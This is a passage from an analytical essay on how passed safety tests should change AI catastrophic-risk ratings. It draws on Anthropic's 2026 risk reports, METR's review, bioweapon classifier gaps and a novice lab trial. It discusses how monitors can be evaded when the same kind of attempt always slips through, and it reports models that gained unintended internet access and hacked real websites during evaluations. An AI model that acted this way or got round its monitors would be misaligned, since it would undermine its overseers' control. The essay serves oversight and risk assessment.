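The reported result also differed from the staff's first answers, since five of the 16 initially said something other than "under 50%". Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question afterwards. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", which may well be true, but the accurate summary is that 15 people ended up below 50% and one didn't answer. METR (2026) treated the miscount as a significant issue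 in the summary of its original review, then dropped the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

METR had no reason to think the follow-ups put strong pressure on anyone, although it saw only summaries of them. Even without pressure, checking only the alarming answers biases the count downward. Suppose five of the 16 really think the model meets the threshold, and about one person in five misreads the question. About four of those five say yes, as do about two of the other 11. The company then talks to everyone who said yes, corrects the two false alarms, and ends up with four. It never finds the person who wrongly said no, because it talks to no one who said no. Following up with some of those people too would have fixed this with fairly little extra work.

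The survey's wording also had smaller problems. Staff read at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a higher safety level. The crucial question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR's randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had also left it sceptical that people can judge such effects in their own work. METR especially doubted that staff could estimate the most anyone might get out of a model they hadn't used for long.

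Two of METR's objections would stand even if the survey had been perfect. The first is that Anthropic gave no explicit argument that AI research is the first dangerous field a model would automate, though METR thinks this is probably correct. The second is that AI could speed up research dramatically without fully automating it. If AI did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress could still become dangerously fast.

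METR nevertheless agreed with the rating because of other evidence. It had measured how long a software task the model could complete, and it had early results from MirrorCode, another programming test. The public had also been using Opus 4.6 for months, and nobody had credibly reported that it was automating a risky field of science.

The lack of reports is better evidence than the lack of incidents usually is. A company that had automated a branch of research would have strong commercial reasons to announce it, and many people were trying. If the model had the ability, somebody would probably have said so by April. Secret use is possible, so the likelihood ratio isn't close to zero, but the lack of reports is still much stronger evidence than a 16-person survey could provide.

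Those months of use came after Anthropic released the model, so they couldn't have supported the rating when the company first needed it. The evidence from them also doesn't carry over to a stronger successor, and METR's review explicitly excludes Claude Mythos Preview. A developer that relies on this kind of evidence will have better support for its previous model's rating than for its newest model's.

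By August, Anthropic rated the same risk "low", with less confidence because its clearest evaluations had saturated. Benzinga reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production systems, and that Anthropic thought this had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. The August report also included a more informative test, CoBench, in which models try to diagnose problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. According to Zvi, the best internal model, known as Model 2, scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. The test leaves out problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably, so the scores understate how much of the ordinary work a model can do. But readers can track the 22-point gap from one report to the next, which they couldn't do with "under 50%".

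### A higher misalignment rating on the same argument

The misalignment rating was "very low but not negligible" in February. In April, in the update for Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", and in August it raised the rating to "low".

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases this rating on eight claims. Misalignment here means, roughly, processing inside the model that a fully informed person would consider unethical or contrary to the principles Anthropic trains it on. Some of it is known. The unknown part may be pervasive, so that it should show up across many situations, or context-dependent, so that it appears only under conditions that tests may miss. As Zvi sets out the argument, the total risk is a sum over these three kinds:

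$$R = \sum_k P_k\,H_k\,(1 - m_k),$$

where $P_k$ is the probability that misalignment of kind $k$ exists, $H_k$ the expected harm if it does, and $m_k$ the share of that harm that safeguards would prevent.

Anthropic claims that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to mitigate the harm if it existed. For the other two kinds of misalignment, it claims that the expected harm is low and mitigation is likely. Much of this depends on the first claim in its list, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them easily plan or act without leaving signs. Anthropic accepts that several of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

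Multiplying the factors as though they were independent can understate the risk. If pervasive misalignment has a 1% probability and safeguards normally fail 30% of the time, the product is 0.3%. But if the model is misaligned and nobody has noticed, it has already got past the testers and will probably get past the monitors too. If safeguards fail 90% of the time in that case, the product is 0.9%. Zvi rejects the "somewhat likely" claim for essentially this reason.

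Zvi's more basic objection is that the total risk can't be "very low" if one part of it is "low", which is how the last of the eight claims rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, where someone plants a flaw on purpose. Anthropic would presumably answer that it used this claim to justify limiting the analysis to misalignment that arises naturally, so the engineered kind isn't part of the total. That would make the ratings consistent, but it also means that readers shouldn't take the risk from all kinds of misalignment combined to be "very low".

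Anthropic raised the rating, apparently without changing its mind about the argument. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) quotes the report as attributing the increase to recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. The report maintained that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'".

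These two positions are consistent if the rating includes the chance that the argument is wrong. Suppose the argument supports a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000, and the risk is 1 in 100 if the argument fails. If incidents raise the chance of failure from 1% to 3%, the total risk rises from about 1 in 9,100 to about 1 in 3,200, even though the argument still supports 1 in 100,000. The Next Web describes the increase as reflecting uncertainty and not new evidence, which seems slightly off to me, since the incidents are evidence about how much to trust the argument.

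Part of the case for low misalignment risk is that Anthropic would notice if its models were doing something seriously wrong. Incidents in one evaluation bear quite directly on that claim. By Zvi's account, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to go back and look. The incidents took place in environments run by third parties, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, so they aren't a clean test of the company's own monitoring. Anthropic later extended that monitoring to most of the internal uses of its most advanced AI agents that it hadn't covered before.

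The monitoring itself shows how a control can be weak on each occasion and still useful. One stage flags suspicious activity, and a later stage filters out false alarms before researchers read about 50 cases a week. Zvi reports that the filter cut false alarms by a factor of about 185 but, in two of the tests, also discarded most of the genuine cases. If the system catches only 40% of harmful attempts and a model makes ten, the chance of catching at least one is

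$$1 - 0.6^{10} \approx 99\%,$$

provided that the misses are random. If the same kind of attempt always gets through, the tenth is as safe for the model as the first. Average detection rates can't tell these two situations apart. Testers would have to look at which attempts the filter discarded and whether they had something in common. A METR staff member who attacked the monitoring did find several new weaknesses, although Anthropic considered none of them as severe as the ones it already knew about.

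METR reviewed the February rating on research, but no outside organisation reviewed the August misalignment rating in the same way. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can request an external review of a risk report but hadn't done so. Anthropic had its model Claude Mythos 5 review the draft, with access to internal documents, code and staff messages. The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes and that the model described the section as largely faithful. The model also wrote that one part was "more reassuring than the full record supports", that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and that some evaluations had leaked into the training data. Anthropic called the criticisms fair.

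A review like this is more informative when it is critical than when it is favourable. A misaligned model would have a strong reason to approve of a report that calls it safe, so a dangerous model is almost as likely to approve as an acceptable one. Specific complaints are useful whoever makes them, if staff can check them against the records. The reviewer also disclosed that the decision to raise the rating was "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides.

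Zvi thinks the risk is at least "low" and is inclined towards "medium". He had expected stronger arguments from Anthropic and assumed these were the best it could find, so he became slightly less confident that the risk was low. This is a correct use of Bayes' rule, because a reader who expects a strong case and gets a moderate one should become more worried, even if every argument points towards safety.

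### Weapons classifiers that were off for eleven months

In February, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low but not negligible. Its evaluations showed that Opus 4.6 had extensive knowledge of biology and chemistry, so the rating relied on controls, including classifiers that block dangerous exchanges as they happen. Anthropic tested these with red teams and a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find ways round them.

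The August report disclosed that the classifiers hadn't covered any conversations with the contractors Anthropic pays, through outside vendors, to converse with its models and give feedback. This gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. The Next Web reports that it involved roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges, or about 2,700 exchanges per person. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations.

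The cause was a software flag meant for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the records that would have shown dangerous requests going through, so nobody could discover the problem from the usual logs.

The February report had also listed as a control the manual vetting of users whom Anthropic exempts from the classifiers. The contractors in effect had the same exemption, but Anthropic didn't vet them. Their vendors screened them, and many of the vendors couldn't have stopped even the less capable attackers that Anthropic worries about. Anthropic acknowledges that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of these vendors, for example in red-teaming.

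This is a failure of operation, not design, and the developer's tests couldn't have revealed it. A red team that attacks the classifier and fails learns that the classifier is hard to beat where it is switched on. Suppose the control removes a fraction $e$ of the risk from the traffic it covers, and a fraction $s$ of the risk comes through traffic it doesn't cover. The share of the inherent risk that remains is

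$$1 - e(1 - s).$$

| Effectiveness where the control runs | Remaining risk with no gap | Remaining risk if 5% bypasses the control |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 24% |
| 95% | 5% | 9.75% |
| 99% | 1% | 5.95% |

A gap in a classifier's coverage matters more when the classifier is more effective. At 80% effectiveness, the gap raises the remaining risk by a fifth, while at 99% it makes the remaining risk nearly six times as high. A developer that credits its classifier with 99% effectiveness after a good test therefore needs much better evidence that the classifier covers everything. To get that evidence, it needs to compare an inventory of every route to the model with the classifier's own records, which more attacks on the classifier cannot replace.

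After finding the gap, Anthropic used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to search everything the contractors had written. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read all of the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

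That conclusion seems reasonable for the traffic as a whole. If none of 50,000 people misused the access, the upper limit on the rate of misuse is about 1 in 17,000 by the rule of three. That limit depends on the search catching every serious case. If Sonnet 5 would have flagged only half of them, the limit doubles to about 1 in 8,300.

The red-teaming transcripts should have been treated with more suspicion. An attacker hired as a red-teamer could have asked dangerous questions without standing out, because the questions would have looked like part of the work. Even if 34 of the 378 transcripts had been real misuse, the random sample of 30 would have had a better than 5% chance of including none of them. Reading all 378 would have taken a few people a few days.

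Anthropic then revised its February rating to "low", saying that the original report hadn't considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. The correction is warranted even if no harm occurred, because the rating described what could have happened. Without it, someone comparing the August and February ratings would see an increase and assume that the models had become more dangerous, when part of the difference came from a mistake in the February rating.

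The discovery also made Anthropic think other gaps of the same kind were more likely. The report describes one on the same platforms. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key also gave them access to Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block biological requests. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. It learned of the problem from an outside tip, which is a reason to leave some doubt in a rating even after a known gap has closed.

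### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Most evidence about AI and biological weapons comes from questions and written plans. In February 2026, Hong and co-authors published a randomised trial that came much closer to the real concern. In it, 153 novices did practical work in a biology laboratory, some with AI models from mid-2025 and some without AI. In the group with AI, 5.2% succeeded, compared with 6.6% in the group without it. A later estimate put the success rate on a single task with AI at 1.4 times the rate without it, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

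This result counts as a pass under the definition used here because the people with AI did no better overall. A developer that had rated its model as a biological risk based on benchmark scores could reasonably argue for lowering the rating.

The trial measured hands-on skill, which is where many experts expect an attack to fail. It had a comparison group, so it estimated how much the model contributed to the novices' performance, not just how well they performed. Under METR's example framework, a real laboratory study is the kind of evidence that could remove a precautionary designation. Developers that raise ratings because models answer biology questions well should also consider a study suggesting that good answers don't translate into good laboratory work. A developer that doesn't lower its rating after such a result would have to explain what result would lead it to do so.

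The first argument against lowering the rating is that the percentages rest on very few successes, 4 out of 77 people with AI and 5 out of 76 without. One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal. A standard calculation puts the success rate with AI at 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.2 to 2.8. The data are therefore compatible with AI greatly reducing novices' success rate or nearly tripling it.

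A likelihood ratio shows how far the headline result should move someone who suspected a real effect. The table compares each possible effect with no effect, giving each hypothesis whatever underlying success rate fits the data best:

| Suspected effect of AI on overall success | Likelihood ratio of the result | A 10% prior becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.72 | 7.4% |
| 2 times | 0.39 | 4.1% |
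| 3 times | 0.14 | 1.5% |

The trial is fairly good evidence that AI did not triple the success rate, but poor evidence against a modest improvement. If AI had doubled the rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have shown a statistically significant difference only about a quarter of the time. Researchers would need around 320 people in each group to detect that difference 80% of the time.

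Unlike the headline result, the single-task estimate suggests that AI helped. If its interval is a 95% interval and roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, there is about an 85% probability that AI helped at least a little, and about a 13% probability that it more than doubled success on a task. Small gains can multiply when a project has several steps. If each of three steps becomes 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole project becomes 2.7 times as likely to succeed. The overall result shows no sign of such an increase, but 2.7 is just inside its interval. The trial can't rule out a doubling of the chance of a successful attack, which Anterola and colleagues suggested as a possible threshold.

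The models in the trial are also more than a year older than the model a developer would be rating in late 2026. The result transfers best to older models that are still in use. Claude Sonnet 4 is about as old as the models that Hong and co-authors tested, and in February Anthropic still offered it with its less extensive protections. For a current model, the trial is mostly a reason to doubt that benchmark scores predict laboratory success, which lowers the estimate somewhat but doesn't replace a new trial.

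A comparison of novices also can't show how much a model would help people with some training, whom a risk register's entry for biological attacks usually covers as well. Trained people might get more help from the same model than novices do, or less.

On balance, the trial supports a somewhat lower risk estimate for novices using 2025 models, reported with its wide interval. It doesn't support lowering the overall biological risk rating of a 2026 model by a level. If the developer's rating already assumed that 2025 models gave novices little practical help, the trial doesn't support any change.

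No developer appears to have lowered a published biological rating because of it. Anthropic raised its correction for known weapons, for reasons unrelated to how well novices perform. For novel weapons, the company's threshold used to apply to a model that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers. Since August it has applied to one that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web reports that Anthropic believes its models may now give such attackers significant uplift but don't meet the new threshold. In February the company had judged that Opus 4.6 couldn't yet give well-resourced groups significant uplift.

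A model rated "below the threshold" in August could therefore be more dangerous than one rated "below the threshold" in February, and a register that recorded only the outcome would show no change. Anthropic may have good reasons for the new wording. Zvi calls the substitution of expertise a reasonable main scenario but worries about the other ways a model could help. Zvi also accepts that developers must sometimes be able to relax a rule, or they would never dare to write a strict one, but complains that they do so too readily, especially when a model is about to cross the old threshold.

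## When to lower the rating, when to keep it and when to raise it

Developers' policies contain little about lowering a risk level, so an assessor with a passed test has to find a rule elsewhere. The evidence so far supports lowering the rating only if all of these conditions hold:

- The existing rating doesn't already include credit for the result.
- The test would probably have caught the danger if it were there.
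- The test covers a step that every pathway needs, or else most of the pathways.
- The system that passed matches the one in use, including its safeguards, tools and users.
- Someone independent of the developer has checked the test and the reasoning based on it.
- The new estimate falls below the edge of a band with room to spare.

Risk managers in government already do some of this. The Department of Finance guidance supports the rule against double counting and has assessors check how a control runs in practice. Under the guidance, testers can range from the control's owner to internal auditors and peers from the same industry, depending on how critical the control is and how complex the testing is. Independent testing is therefore accepted in ordinary practice, but optional. The requirement for it before a catastrophic rating can fall is an inference from how much a developer gains from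 a lower rating. Kaur calls this incentive a conflict of interest that better methods cannot resolve, and wants independent evaluators to judge whether a test's design supports the claim the developer makes from it.

The condition about the test catching the danger comes from research and is rarely met. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures by AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with both an exact count of harmful results and an exact number of trials. Even those counts don't give the test's detection rate. The conditions about pathways and band edges are inferred from the arithmetic in earlier sections and don't appear in any standard or policy described there.

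Matching the tested system to the deployed one is hard because the match has to include the requests people send. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real questions from chatbot users. On a common measure of similarity, the test prompts scored about 0.18 with each other and less than 0.06 with the real questions. The test prompts might still resemble what attackers send, since the real questions came from ordinary users, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic that could be used to check.

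If any condition is not met, the assessor should keep the rating and record the pass as evidence. Keeping the rating is consistent with Bayes' rule as long as the developer updates the probability range beside it after every test. The record should include the configuration, the number of independent trials, the detection rate on a reference model and the unmet condition, so that the next team knows what to fix.

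### A separate field for the strength of knowledge

In a register that shows only a likelihood level, a 2 based on years of data looks the same as a 2 based on a guess. The Norwegian risk researcher Terje Aven has argued for reporting a probability together with the strength of the knowledge behind it. In a register, this could be one more column, graded weak, moderate or strong. The grade would be weak if the figure depends on untested assumptions or experts disagree about it, and strong if there is plenty of relevant data and different methods give similar answers.

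The column matters because the same new evidence can change two equal probabilities by very different amounts. Suppose one safeguard has failed in 1 of 10 trials and another in 100 of 1,000, so both have a failure rate of 10%. One more failure raises the first rate to 18% and the second only to 10.1%. A board that saw only the two rates would have no reason to spend its testing budget on the first safeguard.

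Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, make a similar point with two imaginary hospitals that use the same diagnostic system and report the same 94% accuracy. One hospital introduced the system through a randomised rollout and records every time a doctor overrides it. The other has only the accuracy figure. They argue that only the first hospital can defend a confident decision to use the system. Their "confidence" describes how well the evidence supports a decision, not the probability of harm, and they don't prescribe a way to calculate it.

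The strength-of-knowledge column adds information because even a good probability estimate, which already allows for ignorance, doesn't show how easily it could change. A developer could still lower the likelihood level and protect itself by writing "weak" in this column. A rule that the level can't fall while the knowledge behind it is weak would prevent this. The column also lets a rating reflect a good test when the likelihood level doesn't change. For example, two strong test campaigns might raise the knowledge grade from weak to moderate even if the estimate stays in the same band.

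### When a pass stops counting

If a developer lowers a level because of a test, it should write down what would cancel the reduction. Srivastava and Sah include "temporal validity" among the properties that evidence about an AI system needs, because these systems keep changing after people have assessed them. A pass should lapse after any of these:

- a new version of the model, or a change to its safeguards;
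- new tools or scaffolding;
- wider access, for example a new group of users, permission to fine-tune the model, or release or theft of its weights;
- an incident or near miss involving this system or a similar one;
- a new method of attack that the testers didn't try;
- a fixed date, in case nobody notices the other events.

The rating then returns to what it was before the pass and stays there until someone repeats the test. The system may be no more dangerous than before, but the developer no longer has grounds for the lower rating.

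Even if developers change their products every week, a pass needn't lapse with every update if they decide in advance which changes matter. A new menu in the app doesn't affect whether the model helps with a biological attack, while a new classifier setting might. When it's unclear whether a change matters, developers can run a cheap narrow test. If an update breaks a safeguard badly enough to let through 1% of plain harmful prompts, a run of 520 prompts will reveal it 99.5% of the time. The test can therefore show that an earlier pass has lapsed, even though it is too weak to lower a rating, as long as the developer runs all 520 prompts on each safeguard separately.

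Some findings should raise the rating even after a clean test. The developer may learn that a safeguard wasn't running for some users, or that the entry left out a pathway. Testers may find that the model behaves worse when it doesn't recognise a test. The clean run may itself contain a warning, such as many borderline answers or a score much closer to the threshold than the previous model's. If the testers later find that their method can't break a reference model known to be dangerous, the pass is void and the rating goes back to its earlier level, but no higher.

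### What happens if passes never count, or always do

If a developer adopts a rule that no pass can ever lower a catastrophic-risk rating, its board will soon see the same high rating beside every strong model, whether the safeguards have survived months of expert attack or have never been tested. People who decide on releases will stop consulting the register and rely on some other document. The team that pays for testing will also have a reason to do as little as the rules allow, since only a failure would count.

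The opposite rule, that any pass counts towards a lower rating, is easier to exploit. A developer can choose a test that even a dangerous model would pass, or repeat a good test until the model passes.

Repetition does more damage than it might seem. Suppose a developer runs up to five of the independent campaigns described earlier, with 90% detection and 10% false alarms, and publishes only the first clean one. A dangerous model now gets a published pass with probability

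$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%.$$

A reader who believed there was only one campaign would lower a 10% probability of danger to 1.2%, while one who knew about the practice would lower it only to 4.4%. If the published campaign was the fifth, after four failures, a reader with the complete record would raise the probability to almost 99%.

Kaur recommends that developers register the harm, the detectable rate, the sampling plan and the decision criteria before deciding whether to deploy, so that nobody can redefine success afterwards. Kaur also recommends that independent bodies keep some test sets private, because models and their developers can adapt to public ones. These measures deal with selective reporting and much of the problem of easy tests. They don't help if the developer pays the evaluator and can choose a more lenient one next time, which is a reason to require publication of every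 test the developer commissions.

The six conditions could be so expensive that only the largest companies meet them, which would again leave other developers with no incentive to test. A smaller developer can still get credit for a modest test in its profile of the control, in the strength-of-knowledge column, or in a decision about a product with less at stake. The requirements for lowering the rating of a severity-5 entry should stay strict, because an undeserved reduction mostly harms people who don't benefit from it. But the developer needs to know those requirements before it pays for the test.

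### Reading too much into success

Even honest assessors with no financial interest tend to give success too much credit. Much of the evidence comes from research on near misses, events that avoided disaster largely by chance. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one, and rated both significantly higher than the manager whose mission failed. They treated a lucky outcome as a sign of good judgement.

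In a further experiment, according to the online supplement to Dillon and Tinsley, two groups saw the same data about failures, and one group also read a paragraph about near misses. People with the near-miss information chose the riskier option more often. They felt safer, although they hadn't necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

A board that follows the advice to keep the rating and record the pass could still become more relaxed because the last test went well. It might correctly leave the likelihood at 2 in the register but gradually make riskier decisions.

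Expertise doesn't seem to prevent this. In a later study about hurricanes, described in a press release on Newswise, both members of the public and experts in risk analysis and natural disasters chose less insurance and were less willing to evacuate after a near miss.

How people describe a near miss affects how cautious others are afterward. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) quotes a follow-up study by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, which found that people underestimate later danger when they see near misses as "disasters that did not occur". According to Sandman, who writes about risk communication, people take far fewer precautions after hearing a description of a near miss that stresses resilience. If the description stresses vulnerability, they take about as many precautions as people who heard nothing. An entry that reads "the model resisted all 520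 attacks" is therefore likely to do more harm than one that reads "no harmful output on 520 plain prompts; nobody tried disguised requests".

A passed test may or may not be a near miss. An acceptable model may have passed without any luck. But a dangerous model with a harm rate of 0.1% would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time, and that lucky pass would be a near miss. The assessor can't tell from the result which of the two happened. The experiments used spacecraft and hurricanes, so we don't know how strongly AI assessors would react.

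NASA, an organisation full of engineers, kept making the same mistake before the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. The physicist Richard Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official investigation, that gas had eroded the rings on earlier flights. NASA officials took the safe return of those flights as evidence that they could accept the same risk again.

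On one earlier flight, the erosion had gone a third of the way to the depth at which a ring had failed in an experiment. Officials called this a "safety factor of three". Feynman compared it to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The design has failed even though the bridge is still standing, because the beam wasn't supposed to crack at all. Nobody understood why the erosion was worse on some flights than on others, so nobody could be confident that it wouldn't be three times as deep on the next one.

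The 24 safe Shuttle flights before *Challenger*'s last were weak evidence of safety. Working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, and managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row was $0.99^{24}$, or about 79%, if the engineers were right, and almost 100% if the managers were. The record therefore favoured the managers only slightly, with a likelihood ratio of 0.79, about the same as the 0.77 for the 520 clean prompts. The erosion was evidence in the other direction, and it outweighed all 24 successes if it was even twice as likely on a dangerous design as on a safe one.

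Feynman gave credit for a good record where engineers had understood and fixed the problems. The Shuttle's main engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half of that time. He accepted that many of the early faults were probably gone, and put the remaining chance of a surprise at about 1 in 500 per engine per mission. Managers claimed 1 in 100,000 for the engines too.

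The standard for a pass also became looser. NASA originally approved an engine part for a given running time if two samples had each lasted twice as long without failing. When turbine blades began to crack, it replaced this rule with a limit of 1,375 seconds at full power, the earliest point at which inspectors had found a crack. Inspectors had last seen that blade uncracked at 1,100 seconds, so it might have cracked well before the limit, and later tests did find cracks at 1,150. NASA then argued that a cracked blade wasn't a failure unless it broke completely, a definition under which no engine had ever failed. Feynman allowed that the argument might be correct, since cracks may grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them, but nobody had shown that they always do. A developer that rewords a capability threshold as its models approach it, as Anthropic did in August 2026, should expect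 readers to ask for the same kind of proof. A register can help by recording the definition of a pass beside each result.

### Three cases for the imaginary developer

The developer's estimate of 1 in 900 a year falls in level 2 on the illustrative scale used earlier. To reach level 1, it has to drop below 1 in 1,000.

The table shows the estimate after different tests, first with the developer's assumptions and then with pessimistic ones. The pessimistic column starts from a 20% instead of a 10% chance that the safeguards don't work, and includes a 10% chance that the test measured the wrong thing. It also assumes that the 520 prompts came in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, that half of the red teams' misses come from a shared blind spot, and that their detection rate is at its lower 95% limit.

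| Evidence | Developer's estimate | Pessimistic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 900 | 1 in 480 |
| 520 clean prompts | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 510 |
| Two clean campaigns; method broke the reference model 3 times out of 3 | 1 in 8,800 | 1 in 710 |
| Two clean campaigns; method broke the reference model 14 times out of 14 | 1 in 8,800 | 1 in 1,700 |

With only the 520 clean prompts, the developer should keep the rating at 2. Its own estimate moves from 1 in 900 to 1 in 1,100, which crosses the edge of the band, so applying the scale mechanically would lower the rating. But accounting for the grouping of the prompts alone brings the estimate back inside the band, to about 1 in 980. The test also fails most of the other conditions. A dangerous model could easily have passed it, it covers mainly people who ask directly, and nobody independent has checked it. The developer should record the result,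 narrow its probability range slightly and leave the strength of knowledge at weak.

In the next case, two outside teams work without sharing notes. Each tries and fails to get real help from the deployed model with a laboratory step that every pathway needs and that attackers can rarely manage alone. Beforehand, the same method broke a deliberately weakened copy of the model in all 14 independent attempts, which puts the method's detection rate above 80% with 95% confidence. A group that didn't run the campaigns has checked the weakened copy and the reasoning.

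Here the developer should lower the likelihood from 2 to 1. The earlier rating included doubt about the safeguards, and the campaigns have removed most of it. The estimate stays below the boundary between the two ratings even under the pessimistic assumptions, which are harsher than anyone should use for the entry itself. If there had been only three successes on the weakened copy, the estimate would not have stayed below the boundary under those assumptions, and the developer should have run more attempts before changing the rating.

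The reduction applies only to use through the developer's servers, so theft of the weights needs its own row. The lower level doesn't make the risk acceptable. A yearly chance of 1 in 8,800 is still high for a mass-casualty attack, and the row would stay orange on the New Zealand Government's matrix. The reduction lasts until the model, its tools or its users change.

In the last case, the developer has made that reduction and then discovers that both safeguards were switched off for one group of users. Suppose a tenth of the risk comes through that group, and the yearly chance of catastrophe without working safeguards is 1 in 100, as before. The overall estimate becomes

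$$0.9 \times \frac{1}{8{,}800} + 0.1 \times \frac{1}{100} \approx \frac{1}{900}.$$

The gap has cancelled the entire benefit of both campaigns, so the developer should raise the likelihood to 2 at once. The red teams' result still holds, but only where the safeguards were running. If the developer had run only the 520 prompts and kept the likelihood at 2, the same discovery would raise its estimate from 1 in 1,100 to about 1 in 560. The likelihood would stay at 2, but the developer should still raise the recorded probability range.

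Switching the safeguards back on doesn't restore the lower rating immediately, because finding one gap makes others more likely. If there were a one-in-five chance of another gap of the same size, the estimate would be about 1 in 3,200, which is below the edge, but the one in five is a guess. The level should stay at 2 until someone has compared every route to the model with the safeguards' records. If that search finds no other gap, and the model hasn't changed in the meantime, the two campaigns can count again.
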